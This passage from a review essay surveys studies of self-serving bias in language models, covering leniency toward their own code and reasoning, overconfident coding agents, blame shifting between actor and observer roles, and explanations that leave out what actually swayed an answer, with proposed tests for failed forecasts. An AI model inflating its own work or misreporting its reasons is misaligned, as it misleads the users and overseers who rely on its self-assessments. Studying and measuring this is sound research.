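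But the format account does not explain everything, because Qwen also relied on false steps in its own reasoning, in addition to having trouble naming them. On problems it had solved correctly before, Qwen adopted a false step about 83% of the time when the step was planted in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same step came from an outside role.

The coding results are also hard to explain by format alone. A whole patch is a separate object that the user asks about directly, so addressability should not be a problem. Yet GPT-5 overrated its own failing patches, while Claude Sonnet 4 separated the same patches almost perfectly when they appeared in the same position. Something about a model's own output, perhaps the familiarity that G. and Lindsey measured, seems to matter as well. This doesn't require a motive. The inflated ratings are self-serving in the sense that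 they favor the model's own work, whichever account is right.

The accounts differ on the remedy. If the format causes the leniency, moving a failed forecast out of the assistant turn should remove it, even if the user introduces the forecast as "your forecast from June". If the model favors whatever it believes to be its own, that introduction would bring the leniency back. The small effect of labels on code ratings supports the first prediction, and the ratings of story elements give some support to the second.

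### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

Chatbot users often see a model abandon a correct answer as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both this habit and its opposite, stubbornness, in one experiment. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with an invented accuracy rate. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

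Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted that answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it contained no new information.

In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. Its tendency to keep an answer it could see disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from another model. It then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

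A statement about authorship had a large effect here, unlike in the code ratings, possibly because it contradicted what the conversation implied. Telling a model that an answer in its own turn came from elsewhere may affect it more than telling it that an unfamiliar patch in a user's message is its own.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models' changes in confidence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

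(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.5625,

a drop of about 19 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as the theorem prescribed, on average. In this example, that would take its confidence down to about 27%. It reacted to agreement almost exactly as it should. With the answer visible, it still gave disagreement about twice the proper weight, but the boost from seeing its own answer hid much of this.

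The hedgehogs among Tetlock's experts changed their minds too little after a failed forecast and nearly enough after a correct one. Gemma overreacted to contrary advice, and it stuck to its answer mainly because that answer was visible to it. A model that readily admits a mistake when a user complains may therefore only be reacting to the disagreement. To test whether it can recognize failures, a researcher would also have to criticize some of its correct forecasts and see whether it defends them.

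### Overconfidence in a fresh session

Removing the earlier assistant turn by starting a new session doesn't make a model a good judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the probability of success, some before any work began and others after inspecting the finished patch. None could run the tests that determined success, so each estimate was a forecast.

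| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Estimates made after the work had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than guessing. GPT-5 scored far higher, at 0.99, when it rated its own patches in a fresh session. The gap suggests that this near-perfect baseline depended on the models and tasks in that experiment. The tasks with the lower scores were harder, with changes to about four files on average. When work is difficult to check, a fresh session may remove self-attribution bias, but the model may still be unable to tell success from failure.

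GPT and Gemini were far too confident about each other's patches as well as their own, and favoring their own kind of work does not explain this overconfidence. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did succeed more often, so both models ranked the two sets in the right order.

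Kaddour and colleagues got lower estimates by telling the reviewing agents to find problems. For one patch that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success because the one-line change matched the surrounding code. A reviewer looking for bugs estimated 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. With GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

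Agents asked partway through a task to estimate their chance of success showed similarly uninformative doubt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which point it was too low. It fell by about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail.

These agents were predicting their own success at coding, which differs from predicting what a legislature will do. Forecasting agents also depend heavily on web searches. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that such tools make agents severely overconfident, which they attribute to noise in the retrieved information. A forecasting agent could therefore be overconfident for a reason unrelated to whose work it is judging.

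### When a model grades its own forecast

In the coding experiments, the models had to judge whether a patch would pass tests whose results they couldn't see, but a model grading an old forecast can be shown the outcome. It only has to compare the date of the vote with the deadline to see that the bill passed twelve days late. The Brier score is also the same no matter who made the forecast. Gemma usually corrected a plainly wrong answer about even numbers, even when that answer appeared to be its own, so most models should be able to admit that the bill missed the deadline.

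There is no test for how much credit a forecast deserves when the event came twelve days late, or for whether a vote that fell two short was nearly a success. The off-on-timing and close-call claims depend on judging whether a forecast was "close enough", and this is where a model has the most room to be lenient. Rating closeness is more like rating a story's originality than checking whether code runs, and labels alone shifted the originality ratings.

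None of these experiments tested resolved forecasts, so the size of any such leniency is unknown. A model may also not recognize a forecast as short as "85%" because it has no style, although the paragraph of reasoning beside it might. But Gemma stuck to a single-letter answer, so a model can favor even a short answer when the conversation marks it as the model's own.

A direct test would show the model the same failed forecast twice, once as its own earlier turn and once as a colleague's work. Each time, the model would say whether the event happened by the deadline, then rate from 0 to 10 how close the forecast came to being right. If self-attribution bias carries over to failed forecasts, the answers about the deadline should hardly differ, but the ratings should be higher when the forecast is presented as the model's own.

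## Where models place the blame for failure

A model that admits its forecast failed can blame its own judgment or outside circumstances. Several experiments have tested which explanation models choose, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one, models blamed circumstances for up to 31% of failures when they played the agent responsible, but blamed the agent when they played an outside reviewer. In another, models blamed circumstances in only 4 of 603 sessions.

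None of these experiments used forecasts. They also made different comparisons, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Successes and failures the model never had

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and included an early test of self-serving bias. The researchers told a model that it had either succeeded or failed at a management task, then asked it to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far internal factors explained its performance. The score was the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. A model that answered 7 after a success and 3 after a failure would score (7 − 3) / 7 = 0.57.

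GPT-4o averaged 0.59, so it took much more responsibility for success than for failure. But it had not performed any of the tasks. Malberg and colleagues also didn't ask it to explain the same results for another manager. GPT-4o might assume that managers are usually competent and so blame outside causes when any manager fails.

In another test from the same collection, the model explained a controversial action, once as the person who took it and once as an observer. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for blaming the situation when it was the actor and the person's character when it was the observer. The tests used different questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o's bias looks much smaller when the comparison is with someone else's behavior.

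### One failure, two roles

Psychologists call this difference between roles actor-observer asymmetry. People tend to explain their own failures by the situation and other people's by their character or ability. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested models for it with 200 written records of failed tasks. In half of the records, an AI agent had worked for a human user, and in the other half it had carried out another agent's plan.

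GPT-5.1 wrote the records and was told to leave the cause of the failure debatable. In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up" some code and mentions unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have been careless not to ask for clarification.

Each model judged every record twice, once as the actor, with a system prompt stating that it had done the work, and once as the observer, with a prompt stating that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (a fault in the agent) and an external one (circumstances). The table shows how many failures out of 100 each model blamed on circumstances in one role but on the agent in the other.

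| Model | With a human user: circumstances only as actor | With a human user: circumstances only as observer | With another agent: circumstances only as actor | With another agent: circumstances only as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

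Some of these changes would have happened without any change of role, because models don't always give the same answer twice. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and in all 12 comparisons the models excused the agent more often as the actor. GPT-5.1's split of 5 to 1 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. DeepSeek's split of 31 to 8 is much stronger evidence. Including the cases where it blamed circumstances in both roles, DeepSeek blamed circumstances 61 times out of 100 as the actor and 38 times as the observer.

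The models also treated human users differently from other agents. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both roles in 94% of the failures involving a user, but in only 42% of those involving another agent. It may have learned not to blame users. The records may also have encouraged this answer, because they showed an assistant following a user's literal words and missing the obvious intention, which many people would say a good assistant should have understood. A model can blame a failed forecast on a legislature or a banking crisis without blaming the user, so the failures involving another agent may be the better guide to how models explain forecasting errors.

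The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of self-serving explanation. First, the models had not done the work they judged, so it tested only the effect of telling them that they had. Khullar and colleagues warn that experiments with prewritten material often underestimate a model's leniency toward its own output. Second, the observer was described as a "reviewer", a role that invites criticism, which could have exaggerated the difference between the roles. An observer described only as a colleague would have been a fairer comparison.

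Li and colleagues also included no successes, so the models might have given circumstances just as much credit for those.

### Training a model to give the same answer in both roles

Li and colleagues then trained a model to ignore its role. This required failures with a known cause, so they used a system in which one stage retrieved evidence and another used it to answer a question. The cause was external to the answering stage if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if all the evidence was there but the answer was still wrong. The questions came from FinQA, which covers financial reports, and Spider, whose answers are database queries.

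GPT-5.1 wrote examples of reasoning in three steps, called thesis, antithesis and synthesis. An answering agent might first attribute the failure to incomplete documents, then check them, then name the cause the check supported. For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote one example starting from a defensive actor's view and another from a critical reviewer's, and both had to reach the same conclusion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the three steps, naming the right cause and answering the question correctly. They call the result ReTAS.

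| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA: named the right cause | FinQA: circumstances only as actor | Spider: named the right cause | Spider: circumstances only as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to take each role | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Also told to follow the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

When training rewarded correct answers but not naming the right cause, the actor still had a bias of 16.8% on FinQA and 27.2% on Spider. The full training also reduced the bias on the ambiguous failures. After training on FinQA alone, the model excused the agent only when it was in the actor's role in 11 of the 100 failures involving another agent, down from 29.

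The Spider results are less impressive than they look, because a model that labeled every case "correct" would have been more accurate than ReTAS. It would have been right 65% of the time, since the 1,034 cases in the evaluation set comprised 672 correct answers, 278 reasoning errors and 84 cases that lacked evidence. It would also have shown no actor-observer asymmetry, because its label would not have depended on its role or on anything else. The asymmetry therefore means little without the accuracy, since a model's explanations can be consistent but wrong.

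A forecasting system could use part of this method if it saved the documents the model read. If the model said it had no warning of the amendment dispute, a reviewer could check whether any of those documents mentioned it. The reviewer could not tell from the documents whether an 85% forecast had failed only through bad luck.

### Four excuses in 603 sessions

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match three short written answers to their writers' ages and genders. The writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, had each answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked each model what had led it to its choices.

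Only 4 explanations in 603 sessions contained language blaming the text or the setup, three from DeepSeek V4 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the 603 sessions the model matched everyone correctly, so the rate among failures may be higher than 4 in 603. But it is at most 4 in 136, or about 3%, because 136 of the 219 sessions with no background information contained at least one mistake.

The models could have blamed misleading texts with some justification. Lee chose these texts because they ran against expectations. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual one.

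Lee's models had also made the guesses they were explaining, while the models in Li and colleagues' experiment had not done the work themselves. If models made excuses mainly because they favored their own output, Lee should have found more excuses than Li and colleagues did, but Lee found fewer.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. Lee asked the model what reasoning had led to its choices, and "I associated formal writing with older people" answers that directly. Li and colleagues asked for the primary cause of a bad outcome and allowed only two answers, one of them external. Their records also included someone else the model could blame, whereas Lee's models could blame only the text or the way the task was set up.

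The models may also have been deferring to the person who corrected them. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations with thanks. Gemma overreacted to contrary advice in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, and GPT-5.1 almost never blamed a human user. A user who tells a model that its forecast failed may get a similarly deferential apology, even if the forecast was reasonable.

Lee's count relied on word patterns, such as phrases saying the text was misleading, and nobody checked the results against independent human readings. A search for explicit complaints could miss a sentence like "That answer was unusually formal for a teenager", which shifts some of the blame to the text. Lee also used only three texts on one topic, so a different task might produce many more excuses. A model can also criticize itself without judging well. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping far more often than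 the other models but was the least accurate on the basic task.

### Sharing credit and blame with a partner

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the same task and included both successes and failures. Two players each chose one of nine locations. Locations farther forward offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair ended up midway between their choices and shared the result. Each player then rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

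The researchers ran 800 artificial players, all using Llama 3.3 70B but with different instructions about risk, and compared them with 764 people from an earlier study. On average, people's share of the credit after a reward was 0.081 higher than their share of the blame after an attack. The gap was 0.031 for the artificial players.

The model therefore showed the human bias in a weaker form, but it also used less of the scale. It answered 0.5, an equal split, in 74% of rounds and never gave the maximum of 1. Relative to the variation among players, the two gaps were similar (0.48 standard deviations for people and 0.43 for the model). The model also had access to its earlier answers in a table of past rounds, which may have made it more likely to repeat them.

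The averages for players who chose different locations give a better idea of where the bias lay. Both partners judged the same event, so their shares should add up to about 1.

| Who was judging | Safer partner's share | Riskier partner's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, credit after a reward | 0.469 | 0.656 | 1.125 |
| People, blame after an attack | 0.300 | 0.619 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, credit after a reward | 0.434 | 0.656 | 1.090 |
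| Llama 3.3 70B, blame after an attack | 0.430 | 0.568 | 0.998 |

The totals are approximate because they combine averages over many pairs and rounds. Both people and artificial players claimed too much credit in total. People also accepted too little blame, while the artificial players accepted almost exactly the right amount. Among people, most of the bias came from safer players, who accepted only 30% of the blame after an attack. Safer artificial players took nearly equal shares of credit and blame.

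This suggests that a model might accept fair blame for its failed forecasts and still take too much credit for successful ones. Studying only its excuses would not reveal this bias. However, Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and ordinary forecasting does not involve a partner who shares every result.

### A bias that came from position

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) showed that what looked like a very strong self-serving bias had another cause. In the experiment, six AI agents handled successive steps of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. Each agent could report a problem and name the step where it thought the problem began.

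In one version, each agent worked for a different company, and the agents seemed to protect their employers. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini traced the fault correctly 37.2% of the time when it began at another company, but only 6.1% when it began at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

But ownership and position changed together because six companies each owned one step, so a fault at an agent's own company was also a fault at its own step. The agent finds the problem in the material it has just received, so it naturally blames an earlier step. An agent farther down the chain encounters the same problem more steps after it arose.

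To separate the effect of ownership from that of position, Arslan ran a version in which one company owned all six steps, so no agent could shift the blame to another company. Agents one step away from the fault still traced it correctly anywhere from 5.4% to 97.7% of the time, depending on where in the chain it began. With three companies, agents in the same positions had almost the same accuracy as with one (for example, 97.6% against 97.7%), so ownership made no clear difference.

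A comparison of forecasts could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one model gave the bill an 85% chance in early May, and another gave it the same chance in mid-June, after the amendment dispute had begun. The first model would be right to call the dispute a surprise when explaining its own forecast and a missed warning when explaining the other model's. An experimenter who ignored the dates would mistake this difference for bias. The forecasts also have to be on the same questions, because a model that forecast harder ones would have more legitimate excuses.

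### The missing test on forecasts

No published study appears to sort models' explanations of their own failed forecasts by the excuses Tetlock recorded from experts. The closest work classifies the errors themselves. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to assign a main cause to each of the 100 worst errors in a set of forecasts about company mergers.

| Cause that GPT-5 assigned | Errors out of 100 |
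|---|---|
| The prompt lacked an important fact, or the fact was out of date or wrong | 60 |
| The prompt contained the important fact, but the model gave it too little weight | 20 |
| The model saw the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
| An outside shock that nobody could plausibly have expected | 3 |
| The model invented a fact | 0 |

GPT-5 diagnosed these errors from the outside, so its diagnosis can't show how the forecasting model would have excused them. But it does suggest how often one excuse that experts use, an outside shock, might be valid. If GPT-5 was right, a model that blamed outside shocks for half of these errors would have been wrong in most of those cases. These were the 100 worst errors, so the figures may not apply to ordinary ones.

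The most common cause also suggests an excuse that is not among Tetlock's seven, namely that nobody gave the forecaster the necessary information. An expert on Soviet politics can be expected to keep up with the news, but a model that receives a prepared set of documents may have no way to find what is missing. A model that can search the web has less of an excuse.

A direct test would compare four cases: the model's own misses and hits, and another forecaster's misses and hits. In each case, the model would rate from 0 to 10 how much it agreed with statements based on the expert excuses. The wording has to suit both successes and failures.

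| Excuse | Statement to rate |
|---|---|
| Conditions not met | "The forecast depended on a condition that did not hold." |
| Outside shock | "An unlikely event from outside decided the result." |
| Close call | "The result could easily have gone the other way." |
| Off on timing | "A small change in timing would have reversed the result." |
| Unpredictability | "Nobody can reliably forecast events of this kind." |
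| Bad luck | "The result was mostly a matter of luck." |
| Missing information | "The forecaster had no access to an important fact." |

In the right-mistake excuse, the model says that an error was the safer one to make. This excuse has no equivalent for a correct forecast, so the experimenter could only compare how readily the model used it for its own wrong forecasts and for those of others.

For each of the other excuses, the bias would be

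bias = (own miss − own hit) − (other miss − other hit).

The first bracket measures how much more the model uses the excuse when its own forecast fails, and some of that difference may be justified. The second bracket measures the same difference for another forecaster, and subtracting it leaves the extra allowance the model makes for itself.

The ratings below are invented. They show how three models might rate the statement about an unlikely outside event.

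| Invented model | Own miss | Own hit | Other miss | Other hit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 7.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

For model A, the calculation is (7.0 − 2.5) − (5.5 − 3.0) = 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0. Of these 2 points, 1.5 come from excusing its own misses more than the other forecaster's, and 0.5 comes from crediting outside help less for its own hits than for the other forecaster's.

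Model B blames outside events for its own failed predictions as much as model A does, but it also credits them more for its own successes. It attributes more to circumstances whenever it explains its own results, so the formula shows no self-serving bias. Model C blames itself for failures more than it blames the other forecaster.

The example also shows how the earlier tests could give conflicting results for the same model. Malberg and colleagues compared a model's successes with its failures. By that measure, all three invented models make excuses, including model C, which rates outside events 1 point higher for its misses than for its hits. Li and colleagues compared the actor's failures with the observer's, which would show the same 1.5-point gap for models A and B. Lee looked at how models explained their own choices, without comparing them with another forecaster. A low count in that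 test could come from a model that blames circumstances less for its own mistakes than for others', or from one that seldom blames circumstances for anyone's mistakes.

### Running the test

Tetlock could not control which experts turned out to be right, but an experimenter can control whether a model does. The model would read a briefing on an invented bill and give a probability that the bill will pass by 30 June. It would then learn in one fresh session that the bill had passed by two votes, and in another that it had failed by two votes, with everything else the same. A model that judges fairly should rate the statement about a close call about equally in both sessions, since the margin is the same.

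One weakness of this design is that a model may treat an invented bill as an exercise. Real forecasts that have already resolved would make a useful second test, though the correct and incorrect ones would again differ in ways other than their outcome.

The forecast should be one the model made itself, because merely labelling a forecast as the model's own might not bring out the bias. For comparison, the model would see the same forecast and reasoning attributed to another forecaster. But moving the text from an assistant turn to a user's message could itself change the ratings, since Chen and colleagues found that models flag an error more readily when it also appears outside their own reasoning. Two further versions would separate the effect of attribution from the effect of where the text appears. In one, the user would paste in the forecast and introduce it as the model's own. In the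 other, a different model's forecast would appear in the assistant turn.

The choice of the other forecaster also affects the result. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined how models explain the successes and failures of people from different groups. Models tended to give a person less internal credit for success and more internal blame for failure when two people appeared together than when that person appeared alone. If a model judges the comparison forecaster harshly for such a reason, the formula will overstate the model's bias toward itself. An experimenter could reduce this risk by describing the other forecaster in several ways, such as an unnamed colleague or another model, and by never showing two forecasters in one session.

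Before rating any statements, the model should explain the result in its own words, because a list of excuses may suggest ones it would not otherwise have used. The question should also avoid assigning blame. "What best explains this result?" would work equally well for successful and failed predictions. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does assign blame. When its agent has made a forecast worse, the system tells a model that the agent's change "increased the error" and asks for a one-sentence critique. That may be a sensible way to get a correction, but it gives the model little opportunity to say that the change was reasonable.

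The experimenter would then have to find the excuses in the free answers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) gave a language model written definitions of reasoning patterns and had it score forecasters' explanations for each one. The experimenter could do the same with definitions of the expert excuses, but would have to remove phrases such as "my forecast" to hide from the scoring model whose forecast each answer discusses. People should also check a sample of the scores, because a model could miss indirect excuses, just as word patterns can.

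The test would not need to be very large. Suppose the bias calculated for a single question has a standard deviation of 3 points (another invented figure). With 200 independent questions, the standard error of the average bias would be 3 / √200, or about 0.21 points. A bias of 2 points, like model A's, would be easy to detect, while one of 0.3 could be chance. Because the test covers several excuses, at least one might show a bias by chance, so the researchers should decide in advance how to correct for this.

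## Whether the explanation names the real cause

A model that blames its own judgment for a failed prediction may still misidentify the error. In Lee's experiment on guessing who wrote three short texts, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping most often but was the least accurate. It used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of its 114 explanations, while no other model did so in more than 18. In the passages Lee read, DeepSeek V4 was describing its own reasoning. When the texts came without background information, it matched only 23% of them correctly, while random guessing would average 33%. Its average confidence was 88%, the highest of the six models.

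Each DeepSeek V4 session started with no memory of earlier ones, so this result does not show that the model admitted a mistake and then repeated it. The admission may also be true. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to one of the two adults in 38 of 42 sessions, so stereotyping is a plausible explanation, and a model that stereotypes more often makes more errors for which that explanation is correct.

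GPT-4o attributed the same answer to an adult in 34 of 42 sessions, but it mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. The other model made much the same mistake and mentioned stereotyping 34 times as often. GPT-4o may have described the habit in other words. Either way, a model's readiness to criticize itself is weak evidence of how well it judges.

Lee also found a cause of error that a self-critical model could easily overlook. When Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. When Lee called them answers to a written survey, accuracy stayed at 94%. Some of the model's errors therefore depended on the mention of a college exam. If the model had blamed only its assumptions about formal writing, its explanation would have been candid and plausible but incomplete.

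### Changing one input

A faithful explanation names what changed or produced the answer. A post-hoc rationalization is a plausible reason, given afterward, that did not drive the original judgment. Because the two can read exactly alike, researchers tell them apart by changing one part of the input, asking again, and checking whether the explanation mentioned the part that made the difference.

Psychologists had already asked the same question about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. *Stranger than Fiction* describes their best-known study, in which people chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to prefer the pair farthest to the right but did not mention its position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that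 people answer such questions using general theories about what usually causes a choice.

People can explain their choices more accurately than this. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave to each attribute of the options with the weights that best fit their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. The researchers asked about particular attributes, whereas the people choosing stockings had to think of the cause themselves, and few would have thought of position.

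Such experiments are easier with models because a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first time. Miles Turpin and colleagues helped establish the method in 2023 by planting cues in questions, such as a suggested answer. The models' written reasoning often left out cues that had changed their answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent find odd behavior in a model's responses, then edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. This means randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed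 the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

An investigation like this cost about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues asked another model to predict which edits would change the behavior, and gave it three tools for reading the original model's internal activity. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone did, so looking inside the model was not a good substitute for the investigation.

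The same method could check a model's explanation of the failed forecast that a bill would pass by 30 June.

| Explanation for the 85% | Change to the input | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "I relied on your own estimate." | Remove the user's estimate. | The probability moves away from that estimate. |
| "I trusted the leadership's promise of a vote." | Remove the promise. | The probability falls. |
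| "Nobody told me about the amendment." | Add a sentence about the amendment. | The probability falls. |
| "I overlooked the warning on page 3." | Move the warning to the top. | The probability falls. |

A model's probability can vary between runs, so the experimenter would need to average many runs of each version. If the average was 84% with the user's estimate and 62% without it, the estimate raised the forecast by 22 percentage points, and an explanation that left it out would be missing a major cause.

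These tests can miss a real cause. If the briefing contained both a favorable vote count and a promise from the leadership, and either was enough to produce the 85% forecast, removing one would not change it even if the model had used both. The experimenter would also have to remove both together. The tests can show only what led to the forecast, not what delayed the bill.

### Influence that models leave out

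Users often mention a guess at the answer when they ask a question. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose the effect of such guesses. They gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions in which the user suggested an answer but expressed doubt about it. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or write "none".

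The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four attempts without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it. Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1 to 31% of cases. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
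|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini looks the most open, but it credited suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference. To account for both kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credited and the share of other suggestions that it left out. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, while a model that credited suggestions at random would score 0.50. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.66.

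Leaving out the user's influence is not clearly self-serving. The model takes credit for the user's answer if the suggestion was right, but gives up the legitimate excuse that the user misled it if the suggestion was wrong. The models also wrote these explanations before they were told whether their answers were correct, so they had no failure to explain yet.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to make more accurate statements. They kept each model's reasoning and answer, and rewrote only the last line to match what happened when they removed the information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they shuffled the correct last lines among the examples for one model, Qwen3-8B, its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50, so practice with the format alone did not produce the gain.

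Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning, but accuracy stayed at 0.50 in the final line. A user who sees only the answer would not have benefited from the improvement.

The successful training still left errors in about one in six responses. In 32 of 50 sampled omissions, the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy for search tool output fell from 0.72 to 0.53. A forecasting model that had learned to admit a user's influence might therefore still not mention a misleading search result.

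Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models introspect. A model might learn to recognize questions it could not have answered alone and infer that the suggestion must have mattered. An outsider who knew the model well could make the same inference.

### What models know about themselves

Researchers disagree about whether a model has better information about itself than an outsider does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, to predict Llama's answers from the same kind of examples. Llama's predictions were about 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

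That suggests the model has privileged access, meaning it can draw on information about itself that others cannot see. But Llama's accuracy was still only about 49% after training, up from 26%, and the method failed on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs, such as a story. A forecast that follows several pages of reasoning and web searches is more like these long outputs than like the single character.

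*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an objection to this result. Models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself, so even without introspection, a model could predict itself better than other models can. The paper accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but does not accept that these experiments show models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

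Results from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fit the objection fairly well. They trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for its descriptions of itself, ahead of Qwen3-8B (70) and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (64 or 74, depending on the setup). But two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, did as well as the model itself on this test, both scoring 77.

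A model might also have private information that it doesn't report. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, classifiers that read another model's activity usually did about as well. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activity could stand in for another's. When only one of the two models was right, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage when it trained two large models to predict their own and each other's correctness, though the same overlap could have hidden a small one.

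The best evidence for asking the model comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make simple judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They did this with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

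gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

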